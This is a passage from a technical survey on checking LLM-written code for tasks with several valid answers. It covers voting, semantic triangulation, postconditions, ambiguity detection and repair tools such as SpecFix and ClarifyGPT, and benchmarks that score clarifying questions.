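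More programs make plurality voting worse here. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, prove an upper limit on the chance that voting picks a valid answer when one invalid answer is more common than each valid one. With a lead of 20 percentage points over three valid groups and K programs, the chance is at most

$$3 \, e^{-K \times 0.2^2 / 2}$$

For 300 programs this is below 1%. Yet even with ten programs, the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99%.

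Wrong programs can form the largest group even when the correct programs split into only two. If a share ρ of the programs is correct and divides evenly into M groups, and all the wrong programs form one group, the wrong group is the largest whenever M > ρ/(1 − ρ). When 60% of the programs are correct, two correct groups are enough, since each holds 30% of the programs and the wrong group holds 40%. When 90% are correct, it takes ten correct groups.

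Vaidya and colleagues measured how often this happens in causal reasoning, not in code. A typical task was to name any set of variables to adjust for when estimating the effect of a treatment, and several sets could be valid. In 226 (39%) of the 576 groups of answers that contained at least one valid answer, the most common answer was invalid. Some of these invalid answers may have won because the model rarely found a valid one, rather than because its valid answers were split among several sets.

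Dai and colleagues report a comparable figure for code. In their experiments, which mostly used exact tasks, a wrong group was larger than every correct group in 12% of the cases where the model had written at least one correct program.

Partial credit can reduce the problem. Launer and colleagues tested a voting method that gives a program one point each time another program returns the same output on an input, even if the two differ on other inputs. The method picks the program with the most points. Suppose six correct programs and four wrong ones run on the inputs [-4, 2, 9, 6], [-3, 8] and [-7, 4]. A correct program matches one other program on the first list and the five other correct programs on each of the other two, so it scores 11 points. A wrong program matches the three other wrong ones on every list, so it scores 9, and a correct program wins.

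Partial credit helps only if enough inputs have one right answer. With only the first list, the wrong program would win by 3 points to 1. In a task such as replacing question marks with letters, many inputs allow several outputs, so partial credit would help less. Launer and colleagues' experiment can't show how much less, because LiveCodeBench leaves out inexact problems.

### Semantic triangulation, step by step

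Someone who checks a multiplication by repeating it may make the same mistake again. Dividing the result by one of the factors is a better check, because a mistake in the division is unlikely to match the one in the multiplication. Dai and colleagues apply this idea to programs in a method they call semantic triangulation. The model solves both the original task and a transformed version of it, and the method looks for solutions that are consistent with each other.

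Plurality voting can choose a wrong program, as it would on the letter-replacement problem from CodeElo. The task is to fill the question marks in a string s so that the letters of a second string t appear in order, or to report that this is impossible. Only 7% of GPT-4o's programs were correct, while 23% shared the most common mistake, which was to use up letters of t only when filling in a question mark and ignore matches with letters already in s. Given s = "ab??e" and t = "abcde", these programs fill the gaps with "a" and "b" and then report that no solution exists, although "abcde" is one.

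Triangulation handles the problem in four steps:

1. The model rewrites the task to ask for all permitted outputs instead of one, and writes programs for this version. Given "??" and "a", a correct program e lists all 51 two-letter strings that contain an "a".
2. The model rewrites the task in reverse and writes programs for that version too. Given "??" and a completed string such as "ab", a correct program q lists every t for which "ab" would be a right answer, namely "a", "b" and "ab".
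3. The method runs the programs from the first two steps on sample inputs and looks for a pair, e and q, that agree in both directions.
4. It uses the e from this pair to check the programs for the original task. A program p passes if its output is always in the list, that is, if p(s, t) ∈ e(s, t).

The two-way check in the third step requires that

$$t \in q(s, o) \ \text{ for every } o \in e(s, t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad o \in e(s, t) \ \text{ for every } t \in q(s, o)$$

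The first condition detects outputs that shouldn't be in e's list. If e wrongly includes "bb" for "??" and "a", a correct q returns only "b" and "bb" for "??" and "bb", so "a" is missing. The second condition detects outputs missing from e's list. Suppose e lists only strings that begin with "a". For "??" and "ba", a correct q returns "a", "b" and "ba". Since these include "a", e's list for "??" and "a" should contain "ba", but it doesn't.

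In the fourth step, the program with the common mistake fails on "ab??e" and "abcde" because it reports no solution, while the list contains one string, "abcde". The correct program returns "abcde" and passes. On an input with several right answers, such as "??" and "a", any of the 51 strings would pass, so correct programs don't have to agree with each other.

Comparing the original programs directly with q would reject correct ones. The correct program in Dai and colleagues' paper fills any spare question marks with "a". Given "??" and "b", it returns "ba". The reverse program lists "a", "b" and "ba" as the strings that permit this result. A direct comparison would require the original program to return "ba" for all three, but it returns "aa" for "a". The list of permitted outputs avoids this conflict.

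The list alone isn't enough either, because a faulty e could list all 676 two-letter strings for "??" and "a", and a program that returned "zz" would then pass. The comparison with q is meant to exclude such lists.

### Why a match is better evidence

Dai and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for triangulation. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, 50% contain one mistake and 20% contain another. If two independently written programs agree, the probability that they are correct is

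$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.24$$

This is lower than the 30% for a single program, because the common mistake agrees with itself so often.

Now suppose that each mistake in the original task matches exactly one mistake in the transformed task, but the common mistake in one matches the rare mistake in the other. If the correct program is equally likely in both tasks, the probability that a matching pair is correct becomes

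$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.31$$

Wrong programs now match less often, and correct ones match as often as before. The drop in wrong matches depends on the one-to-one correspondence between mistakes. If a flawed solution to the transformed task could match many wrong programs, chance matches would be common. When Dai and colleagues removed some of the required conditions from their checks, the probability that a matching program was correct fell by 23%.

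The general proof covers less than the method does because it assumes that each task has exactly one solution, so it doesn't apply to inexact tasks. It also shows only that a suitable transformation exists, and constructs it using knowledge of which tasks a model confuses, which nobody has in practice. Experiments are needed to determine whether reversing a task separates the mistakes well enough.

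### Results on exact and inexact problems

Dai and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 LiveCodeBench problems and the 31 inexact CodeElo problems for which they had written checkers. Each model wrote 30 programs per task. The tool tries several kinds of triangulation, including simpler ones for exact tasks, and returns nothing if none succeeds.

Their main measure is reliable accuracy, the share of returned programs that are correct. Tasks for which a method returns nothing don't count.

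| Triangulation compared with | Problems | Gain in reliable accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 175 from LiveCodeBench | 0.075 | 0.025 to 0.126 |
| Plurality voting | 31 inexact | 0.296 | 0.165 to 0.440 |
| Model-written postconditions | 31 inexact | 0.237 | 0.111 to 0.379 |
| Majority voting | 31 inexact | about 0.10 | not statistically significant |

Much of the 0.296 gain over plurality voting may come from declining to return a program for some tasks. Plurality voting always returns one, even when all 30 are wrong, and GPT-4o's programs for the inexact problems were correct only about 10% of the time. A method that skips tasks with no correct program will score higher on this measure even if it finds no additional correct programs.

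Majority voting is a fairer comparison because it can also return nothing, but the advantage over it on inexact problems could be due to chance. The size of the advantage also varies by model. Majority voting was competitive for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only 12.5% of the programs it returned for DeepSeek-V3 were correct. With 31 tasks, this must be 1 of 8, 2 of 16 or 3 of 24. A larger set of inexact problems would be needed to tell whether the advantage is due to chance.

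Triangulation's clearest advantage is that it can choose a correct program even when few of the candidates are correct. In the letter-replacement problem, it picked one of the 7% of programs that were correct, which majority voting can never do. On LiveCodeBench with GPT-4o, it found correct programs for five problems where majority voting returned nothing.

Triangulation isn't better than majority voting on every measure. Dai and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times on 50 tasks and calculated overall accuracy, which counts a task as a success if the method returns a correct program, or returns nothing when no correct one exists. On average, triangulation scored higher than majority voting with GPT-4o (65.9% against 62.4%) and DeepSeek-V3 (68.1% against 66.0%), but lower with Gemini (69.6% against 73.1%).

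### Postconditions from the same model

A correctly written postcondition also accepts every right answer, so it is an obvious alternative to triangulation. Dai and colleagues had the models write postconditions as short Python functions and chose programs by how well the programs and postconditions agreed. On the inexact problems, this method worked better than plurality voting but often failed to separate right programs from wrong ones.

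For the letter-replacement problem, 73% of GPT-4o's postconditions didn't fully check an output reporting that no solution exists. The faulty program wrongly reports this for "ab??e" and "abcde", so the postcondition accepted both the faulty program and the correct one.

In another case, the postcondition repeated the program's mistake. A LiveCodeBench problem requires choosing at least as many black balls as white ones. GPT-4o's program always chose equal numbers, and an independently written postcondition did the same calculation, so it accepted the result.

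Among the LiveCodeBench postconditions that accepted at least one program, 15% couldn't distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one, and 36% of these, or only about 5% of the postconditions, led to a wrong choice. Still, the result is less encouraging than the high bug-detection rates in the two-language experiment. The buggy programs in that experiment came from other sources, while here the same model wrote both the programs and the postconditions, as it would for an ordinary user.

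### Failures and cost

Dai and colleagues examined the cases in which triangulation chose a wrong program or missed a correct one. In 51% of these failures, the model couldn't solve the transformed task. In another 15%, it had transformed the task incorrectly, for example by shortening "the maximum value at any time" to "the maximum value". In both kinds of failure, the method usually returned nothing.

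The other 34% were wrong choices. In half of them, the solutions to both versions contained the same error, often because the reverse program used a solution to the original task as a component. A program that finds every t by trying each one in a faulty forward program will agree with that program. Most of the rest happened because the test inputs didn't expose the mistake.

Some tasks are hard to reverse, including the running example, "Return a positive element of a list", since infinitely many lists contain a 3. Dai and colleagues let a program return part of an infinite set if it marks the set as incomplete. A check on anything outside that part then counts as inconclusive, and the method accepts a pair only if fewer than a third of its checks are inconclusive. For the running example, nearly all checks would probably be inconclusive, so the method would return nothing, although a one-line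 checker could test the answers.

Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, because a huge number of inputs can share the same answer. Dai and colleagues also expect difficulty with tasks that ask for the best solution, such as a shortest route. With GPT-4o, the version of the method designed for inexact tasks produced usable transformations for only 16 tasks across both sets of problems.

This version also takes much more time than voting and uses many more tokens, the word fragments by which model providers charge. The table gives the averages.

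| Model | Plurality voting | Postconditions | Triangulation for inexact tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 s, 8,835 tokens | 56 s, 23,073 tokens | 183 s, 39,630 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21 s, 3,957 tokens | 31 s, 40,339 tokens | 76 s, 51,310 tokens |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 s, 7,158 tokens | 26 s, 59,160 tokens | 88 s, 88,821 tokens |

It takes 3.6 to 7.6 times as long as plurality voting and uses 4.5 to 13 times as many tokens. The extra time and tokens may be acceptable for an important program, since using them for more votes wouldn't help when the largest group of agreeing programs is wrong.

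All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models could change the results in either direction. They would solve more of the transformed tasks, removing the most common cause of failure. But the low detection rates for the Claude 4 models suggest that stronger models make more consistent mistakes, and they might repeat some of these on the transformed task.

### Judging one program at a time

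Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, object that voting and incoherence need many programs and rely on wrong ones behaving differently. Their method, TRAILS, examines a single program. A language model reads the description and generates at most nine varied inputs. TRAILS runs the program on each input, then gives the model the description, the input and the output. The model judges whether the output is right without seeing the code, and TRAILS counts the program as correct if enough of its outputs pass.

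Hiding the code prevents the model from following the program's faulty logic. In one example, a program decides whether Alice or Bob wins a coin game. A model that saw the code accepted the wrong answer, "Bob", but when it saw only the rules, the input and the answer, it worked out that Alice moves first and wins. On contest problems, TRAILS improved a standard measure of agreement with the true verdicts by up to 39% compared with asking a model directly about the code.

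This procedure doesn't require a single right answer. Given [1, -1, 3] and an output of 3, the model only has to check that 3 is in the list and positive. However, TRAILS discards inputs that crash the program, because either the input or the program could be at fault. A program that works on most lists but crashes on some valid ones could therefore pass. The method also depends on the model judging outputs correctly, which is hard for tasks like the garden problem.

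## Can ambiguous descriptions be found and repaired before code is marked?

TRAILS, voting and triangulation all use the task description unchanged. If "distinct" can mean two things, any of these methods may pick a program that fits the wrong meaning. An alternative is to find the flaw first, then rewrite the description or ask its author what it means. Researchers have estimated how much harm such flaws do by deliberately introducing them into good descriptions and counting how many more programs fail.

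### Adding defects on purpose

*When Prompts Go Wrong* used GPT-4 to rewrite the descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP by making them ambiguous, leaving out a requirement, or adding one that contradicts another. Five researchers read the results, judged 85% of them natural and found the intended defect in 93%. The team corrected the rest by hand. One MBPP task is to find the volume of a triangular prism. When the word "triangular" was removed, a model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input.

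Pass@1 fell sharply for all seven models in the study. These are the results for two of the larger ones:

| Model and benchmark | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 38.6% | 10.4% | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP | 50.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 14.7% |

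At least 95% of GPT-4's HumanEval programs still ran without errors, so a user would rarely get any warning.

In *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested milder defects on ten models, some of them newer. They had GPT-5-mini remove a single requirement, replace precise words with vaguer ones, or add typing errors. Removing a requirement did the most damage, lowering pass@1 by 7.9 to 15.3 points on HumanEval and 5.1 to 10.8 on MBPP. Vaguer words lowered it by up to 12.2 points on HumanEval but at most 3.2 on MBPP, and typing errors made little difference.

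Removing a requirement affected scores on LiveCodeBench much less. Nine of the ten models changed by two points or less, and GPT-5-mini lost four. Akli and colleagues attribute this to the examples in contest problems, which often repeat what the text says. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. Without the words "distinct positive", the task has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum as small as one likes. But one of the examples gives 3 for n = 2 and k = 6. If the numbers could be equal, the answer would be 1 + 1 = 2, and if zero were also allowed, it would be lower still. A model can work out the missing words from this example.

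The small net change on LiveCodeBench also reflects changes in both directions that nearly cancel out. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports that for every 100 programs that went from passing to failing on LiveCodeBench, 99 went from failing to passing, compared with 40 on HumanEval. In one problem about the shortest trip through a set of cities, a model used the wrong method until the researchers removed the upper limit on road lengths. They think the model had associated the limit with a different solution. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since any rewording can change the result when a model only just gets a program right or wrong. But chance is a less likely explanation for the 69 problems that improved for several models.

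### Wrong code or another reading?

Both injected-defect studies marked the programs with the benchmarks' original tests. MBPP's task 12 asks for a function that sorts a matrix "in ascending order according to the sum of its rows", and the damaged version leaves out "in ascending order". A program that sorts in descending order is correct for the damaged text but fails the tests. The drops in pass@1 therefore come both from programs that are wrong under any reading and from programs that are right under a reading the author didn't intend. Telling them apart would require a set of tests for each reading.

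Contradictory descriptions are the extreme case, since no program can meet all their requirements. GPT-4's 6.7% pass rate on contradictory HumanEval descriptions therefore shows only how often it happened to ignore the requirement that conflicts with the tests.

A program that correctly follows the other reading doesn't help someone who wanted ascending order. So the studies do show that unclear text often leaves users without the program they wanted, but not how much of the problem comes from programming mistakes.

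### Looking for disagreement among programs

Models are poor at spotting unclear descriptions when simply asked to. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, seven models sorted 300 clear and 300 damaged descriptions. The best correlation between a model's answers and the correct labels was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) groups a model's programs by their outputs, as voting does, and treats the description as ambiguous if there is more than one group. Valentin and colleagues treat differing outputs as a sign of error, but correct programs can also give different outputs when the description is inexact.

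Semantic entropy measures how widely the programs spread over the groups. If group j contains a share $p_j$ of the programs, it is

$$SE = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

It is 0 if all the programs behave alike. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.33 if the programs split 90% to 10% between two groups, and 0.69 if they split evenly.

### How SpecFix rewrites a description

Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, present SpecFix, a tool that rewrites descriptions without asking anyone. It relies on the examples that many descriptions contain, and it works as follows:

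1. A model writes 20 programs from the description and a set of test inputs. SpecFix groups the programs by their outputs.
2. It calculates the semantic entropy and the example consistency, which is the average share of the description's examples that a program satisfies.
3. If the entropy is 0 and the consistency is 1, it leaves the text alone.
4. Otherwise, it chooses a target program. If any group satisfies all the examples, the target comes from the largest such group. If none does, the model tries to repair a program from the largest group so that it satisfies them.
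5. The model compares the target with the rejected programs and makes a small change to the text that allows the target and excludes the others.
6. The model writes new programs from the new text. SpecFix keeps the text if consistency has risen and entropy has fallen (presumably, a measure that is already perfect only has to stay so). It repeats this up to three times.

One HumanEval description contains the instructions "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Its example requires both changes to be made to vowels, but only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs did this. The other 90% swapped the case of consonants only. The entropy was therefore 0.33 and the consistency 0.1. SpecFix added "Additionally" before the second instruction, and all the new programs were correct.

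In the task of deleting repeated connections, all 20 programs kept one copy of each, although the example showed that every copy should be deleted. The entropy was 0, so grouping alone would have missed the mistake. The example revealed it, and SpecFix added a sentence to the description saying to keep only connections that appear exactly once.

Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with three models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. It changed 23.9% of the descriptions, and pass@1 on those rose by an average of 33.66% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. Across the whole benchmarks, they report an absolute increase of 4.3%, but this figure is also relative. The scores in their results rise by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

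Most of the gain comes from the examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, reducing entropy alone improved pass@1 by 0.9%, improving consistency alone by 4.2%, and doing both by 6.8%. This makes sense because an example shows what the author wants, whereas low entropy only means that the programs agree. But in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark, the share of tasks with at least one passing program fell slightly after repair, probably because some of the new descriptions excluded the reading that the tests require.

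Average pass@1 on the changed descriptions also rose by 9.6% for models that hadn't taken part in the repair. So at least some of the flaws were in the descriptions, not just in one model's understanding of them.

### Asking the user

If the description has no useful example, someone has to supply the missing information. ClarifyGPT takes one program from each group and has the model identify why they differ and write questions for the user. For "sort a list of elements", a question might be whether the order should be ascending or descending. ClarifyGPT adds the user's answers to the description, and the model writes a new program.

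Mu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 427 MBPP tasks. Their system flagged 140 of them as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, and pass@1 rose from 70.96% to 80.80%.

The people who answered could see the benchmark's tests, including the expected outputs. In a second experiment, a language model with access to the tests played the user. Answering from the tests is a reasonable way to convey what the author wants if the task is ambiguous. If the task is inexact, however, the answers reveal which of several correct outputs the tests accept, and the score rises because the program now matches the reference solution, even if the original program was correct.

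When Jia and colleagues adapted ClarifyGPT to answer its own questions from the examples in the description, its effect on pass@1 ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.2. On the task about swapping cases, it generated five questions, four of them unrelated to the differences between the programs. So the benefit seems to depend heavily on how much information the person or model answering the questions has.

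Users can also answer by judging a test, an approach that Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, introduced with a system called TiCoder. A model writes programs and tests, and the system runs every program on every test. It first shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly, because either answer will then eliminate many of them. With $G^+$ as the programs that pass a test and $G^-$ as those that fail, the score of a test is

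$$s = \frac{\min(|G^+|, |G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|, |G^-|)}$$

A five-five split scores 1 and a nine-one split scores 0.11. The user says whether the test should pass, should fail or has an invalid input, and the system removes the programs that contradict the answer.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), 15 programmers had to find the correct program among five suggestions. They succeeded in 40% of tasks without help and in 84% when they first accepted or rejected two tests. When they had to supply the tests' expected output themselves, they succeeded in 64%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over having no help. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone shown the correct answer for [1, 2, 4, 6], which is 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to write the answer themselves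 put 3.

Asking users to judge tests works badly when the description is inexact. Suppose the system asks whether `positive_element([1, -1, 3]) == 1` should pass. If the user says yes because 1 is fine, the system removes the programs that return 3. If the user says no because the answer doesn't have to be 1, it removes the programs that return 1. Calling the input invalid would remove no programs, but the input is valid. It would be better to ask whether 1 and 3 are each acceptable, without treating acceptance of one as rejection of the other.

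### When all the programs make the same choice

Methods that detect ambiguity by looking for disagreement miss it if a model always interprets the description the same way. Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse, and they call it "detrimental" if the interpretation is also wrong according to the benchmark.

The main example is MBPP's task 294, which asks for the maximum of a mixed list. For the list with 2, 3.5 and a word, all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs return 3.5 instead of the required 2. They therefore fall into one group, the entropy is 0, and ClarifyGPT asks no clarifying question.

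An example in the description would help only if it contained a decimal larger than every integer. For example, a list with 2, 3 and a word gives 3 under both numerical readings. TiCoder could show the user the right input only by luck, because it gives a score of 0 to any test on which all programs agree. If it did, and the user gave 2 as the correct output, TiCoder would remove every program. That would reveal the misunderstanding, but the model would still have to write a new program.

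Richter and Papadakis had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each write up to ten programs per task, then counted the tasks on which all ten behaved alike and failed. On the original descriptions, this happened for 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks, about 3% or more of HumanEval tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. On MBPP descriptions to which other researchers had added defects, the share rose to between 23% and 55%.

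Generating more programs helps only a little. For GPT-4.1-mini on MBPP, the share was 11.1% with ten programs and 8.5% with 25. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the model follows any other reading with a probability of at most ε, one needs

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log (1-\epsilon)} \right\rceil$$

programs that all agree. With ten programs and 95% confidence, ε is 26%, so the model could still follow another reading a quarter of the time. Reducing ε to 1% takes about 300 programs, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost $391 for the 378 tasks in MBPP+ with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the user would learn only what the model tends to write, which may never include what the author meant.

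They also repeated ClarifyGPT's procedure with GPT-4.1-mini, using a simulated user who knew the intended program. On the ambiguous MBPP descriptions, asking questions raised the pass rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, well below the 75.8% on the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, the programs agreed on a wrong answer from the start, so the system never asked a question. After all the questions, the programs agreed on a wrong answer on 48.7% of the tasks. Some questions were about a minor difference between two wrong programs, and the answers made the programs agree without making them correct.

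### Misreading or coding error?

Richter and Papadakis describe a consistent wrong answer as a single incorrect interpretation. This fits task 294 but fits LiveCodeBench less well, where problems are hard and usually have careful statements with examples. A model can interpret such a problem correctly and still choose an algorithm that misses a case, and it may do so ten times in a row.

Their results support this explanation. Adding defects multiplied the rate of consistent failure by 1.45 to 5.53 on MBPP, but by only 0.92 to 1.00 on LiveCodeBench. If most of the consistent failures on LiveCodeBench came from misreading, removing information should have made them more common, although the examples probably made up for some of what was removed.

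The results from simulated questions support the same conclusion. On LiveCodeBench, the questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate from 25.2% to 26.4%, compared with 28.1% for the original statements. So even perfect repair of the added defects would have helped with only about 3% of the tasks. The original statements could also have flaws, but someone would have to read the failures to find out. They could also give the model an unambiguous restatement of the problem, without hinting at the method, and check whether it gives the same wrong answer.

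The difference matters for a tool that decides when to ask a question, because learning what the author wants can correct a misreading but not a faulty algorithm. The 32% on LiveCodeBench is good evidence that programs can agree and still be wrong, but weak evidence of how often models misread task descriptions.

### A detector that reads only the text

A detector that doesn't use the programs can't be misled when they agree. Akli and colleagues trained such a detector, SpecValidator, by adjusting a small part of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It sorts descriptions into four classes: clean, vaguely worded, missing a requirement, or badly formatted. Its F1 score was 0.804, a measure that combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.557 with four examples in the prompt, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.469 with none.

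SpecValidator has the most trouble telling a clean description from one with a missing requirement, which is also the most harmful defect. Unlike vague words and typing errors, a missing requirement leaves no trace in the text. SpecValidator also had an advantage in the comparison with Claude and GPT, because it was trained on the same kind of artificial defects that it was tested on.

The researchers therefore also ran it on 456 original descriptions. It flagged 83 of them, 33 from MBPP and 50 from LiveCodeBench. Three researchers read the 33 MBPP descriptions and agreed that 24 lacked a requirement. This is encouraging, but nobody read the unflagged descriptions, so it isn't clear how many flaws were missed.

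The 50 flagged LiveCodeBench problems were not read for the paper, which argues that they must be defective because models do badly on them. On average, 7.7 of the ten models failed each flagged problem, but the models' scores on the whole benchmark imply an average of 7.6 failures per problem. The flagged problems were therefore barely harder than the rest, and the failures are no evidence that their descriptions are flawed.

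### Should a benchmark reward a question?

A model given task 294 could ask whether decimals count, write the program and state its assumption that they do, or guess. An ordinary benchmark runs whatever the model returns as code, so a question fails, a stated assumption gets no credit by itself, and a lucky guess gets full marks. If a model would guess right 10% of the time, guessing scores 0.1 on average and asking scores 0, so the better strategy is never to ask.

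If some models' training used similar rewards, this could partly explain why they ask so rarely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of simulated office tasks with missing information, and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Several benchmarks from 2026 score the questions themselves. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, took 419 LiveCodeBench problems and deleted one to three details from each. Every deleted detail has a matching question and answer, and the model may ask one question at a time before it writes the program. Their main score rewards asking the right questions early:

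$$\text{TKQR} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \Bigg/ \sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here n is the number of questions the model asks, K is the number of missing details, and $h_i$ is 1 if question i asks about a detail not yet covered and 0 otherwise. Suppose two details are missing, and the model asks about one in its first question and the other in its third, with a useless question in between. The score is (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.63), or 0.92. A model that asks about one detail in its first question and then stops scores 1, even though it missed the other, so Fang and colleagues add a second score for the number of rounds.

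The study found that models that write good code don't necessarily ask good questions. Extra reasoning improved the code but hardly improved the questions, and results got much worse as the number of missing details grew.

A benchmark that includes only unclear tasks can't penalise a model for asking about everything. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing questions, therefore adds the 80 complete descriptions that come with ClarifyCodeBench. It measures precision as the share of all questions that ask about a missing detail, so every question about a complete description lowers the score. *ClarEval* (2026) also penalises redundant questions.

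Asking a good question and using the answer are different skills, so *SWE-Clar* (2026) measures them separately. It saves the conversation once the agent has finished asking questions, then starts two independent runs from it. In one, the agent writes the software, which is then tested. In the other, the agent answers an examiner's questions about what the client wants. If both happened in one run, these questions could reveal requirements that the agent had missed.

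*AM-Bench* (2026) scores an agent's questions without anyone having to answer them. If an agent asks for information that the task requires, it receives its average score from three runs with the full description, so an agent that succeeds in two of those runs gets 0.67. This is generous, because an agent that asks about only one of two missing details gets the same credit as if the user had supplied both. An agent that only notes its uncertainty gets no such credit.

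None of these scoring rules gives separate credit for stating an assumption, though that may be the most useful response when asking a question would delay the work. A benchmark could give this credit by keeping tests for each plausible reading and running the ones that match the stated assumption. For task 294, a program that returns 3.5 would pass if it came with a note that decimals count. It might score slightly below full marks, since the user may have to ask for a change, but above a program that returns 3.5 without comment.

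The marks a model gets for asking a question should depend on how much the question burdens the user. Suppose asking loses the model a share c of the marks, and the answer leads to a correct program. The model should then ask when its chance of guessing right is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it should ask if it is less than 80% sure. For an inexact detail, any choice is right, so the model shouldn't ask.

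The new benchmarks can't test this last case well. ClarifyCodeBench has to count missing rules for breaking ties and formatting output as ambiguities, because the original tests accept only one result. But a real user might not care which of two tied items comes first, and a model trained on these scores would learn to ask anyway.

### Repairing ambiguity without removing every choice

A description can still be inexact after someone repairs its ambiguity. For example, once the meaning of "distinct" is settled, "find three distinct elements that sum to zero" may still have several correct answers. A good repair can leave that inexactness in place if a checker is used to test whether each answer is valid.

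SpecFix goes further and aims for an entropy of 0, where all the generated programs behave the same. For "Return a positive element of a list", some programs might return the first positive element and others the last. SpecFix would treat this difference as a fault, pick the larger group and might add "first" to the description. The programs would then agree and an equality test would work, but SpecFix would have added an unwanted requirement. If the description contained an example that gives 1 for [1, -1, 3], SpecFix would treat the example as evidence that "last" is wrong.

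Such additions can make the program slower or more complicated. A program that may return any positive element can stop at the first one it finds, but if the repair happens to require the smallest, the program has to read the whole list. Similarly, a rule for choosing among equally short routes may require a more complicated algorithm, even though no user will notice the difference.

Repairing descriptions can also make them much longer. When GPT-4o wrote SpecFix's changes, the descriptions grew by 66% on HumanEval+ and 237% on MBPP+. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with AI, points out that ordinary programming has always relied on unwritten assumptions. It argues that full precision only moves the work to the specification, which for a real application is often harder to write than the program.

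When a tool finds some programs that return the first positive element and others that return the last, it could avoid most of this by offering the user three answers: the first, the last, or either. If the user chose "either", the tool would write "any positive element" in the description and give the tests a checker that accepts both.
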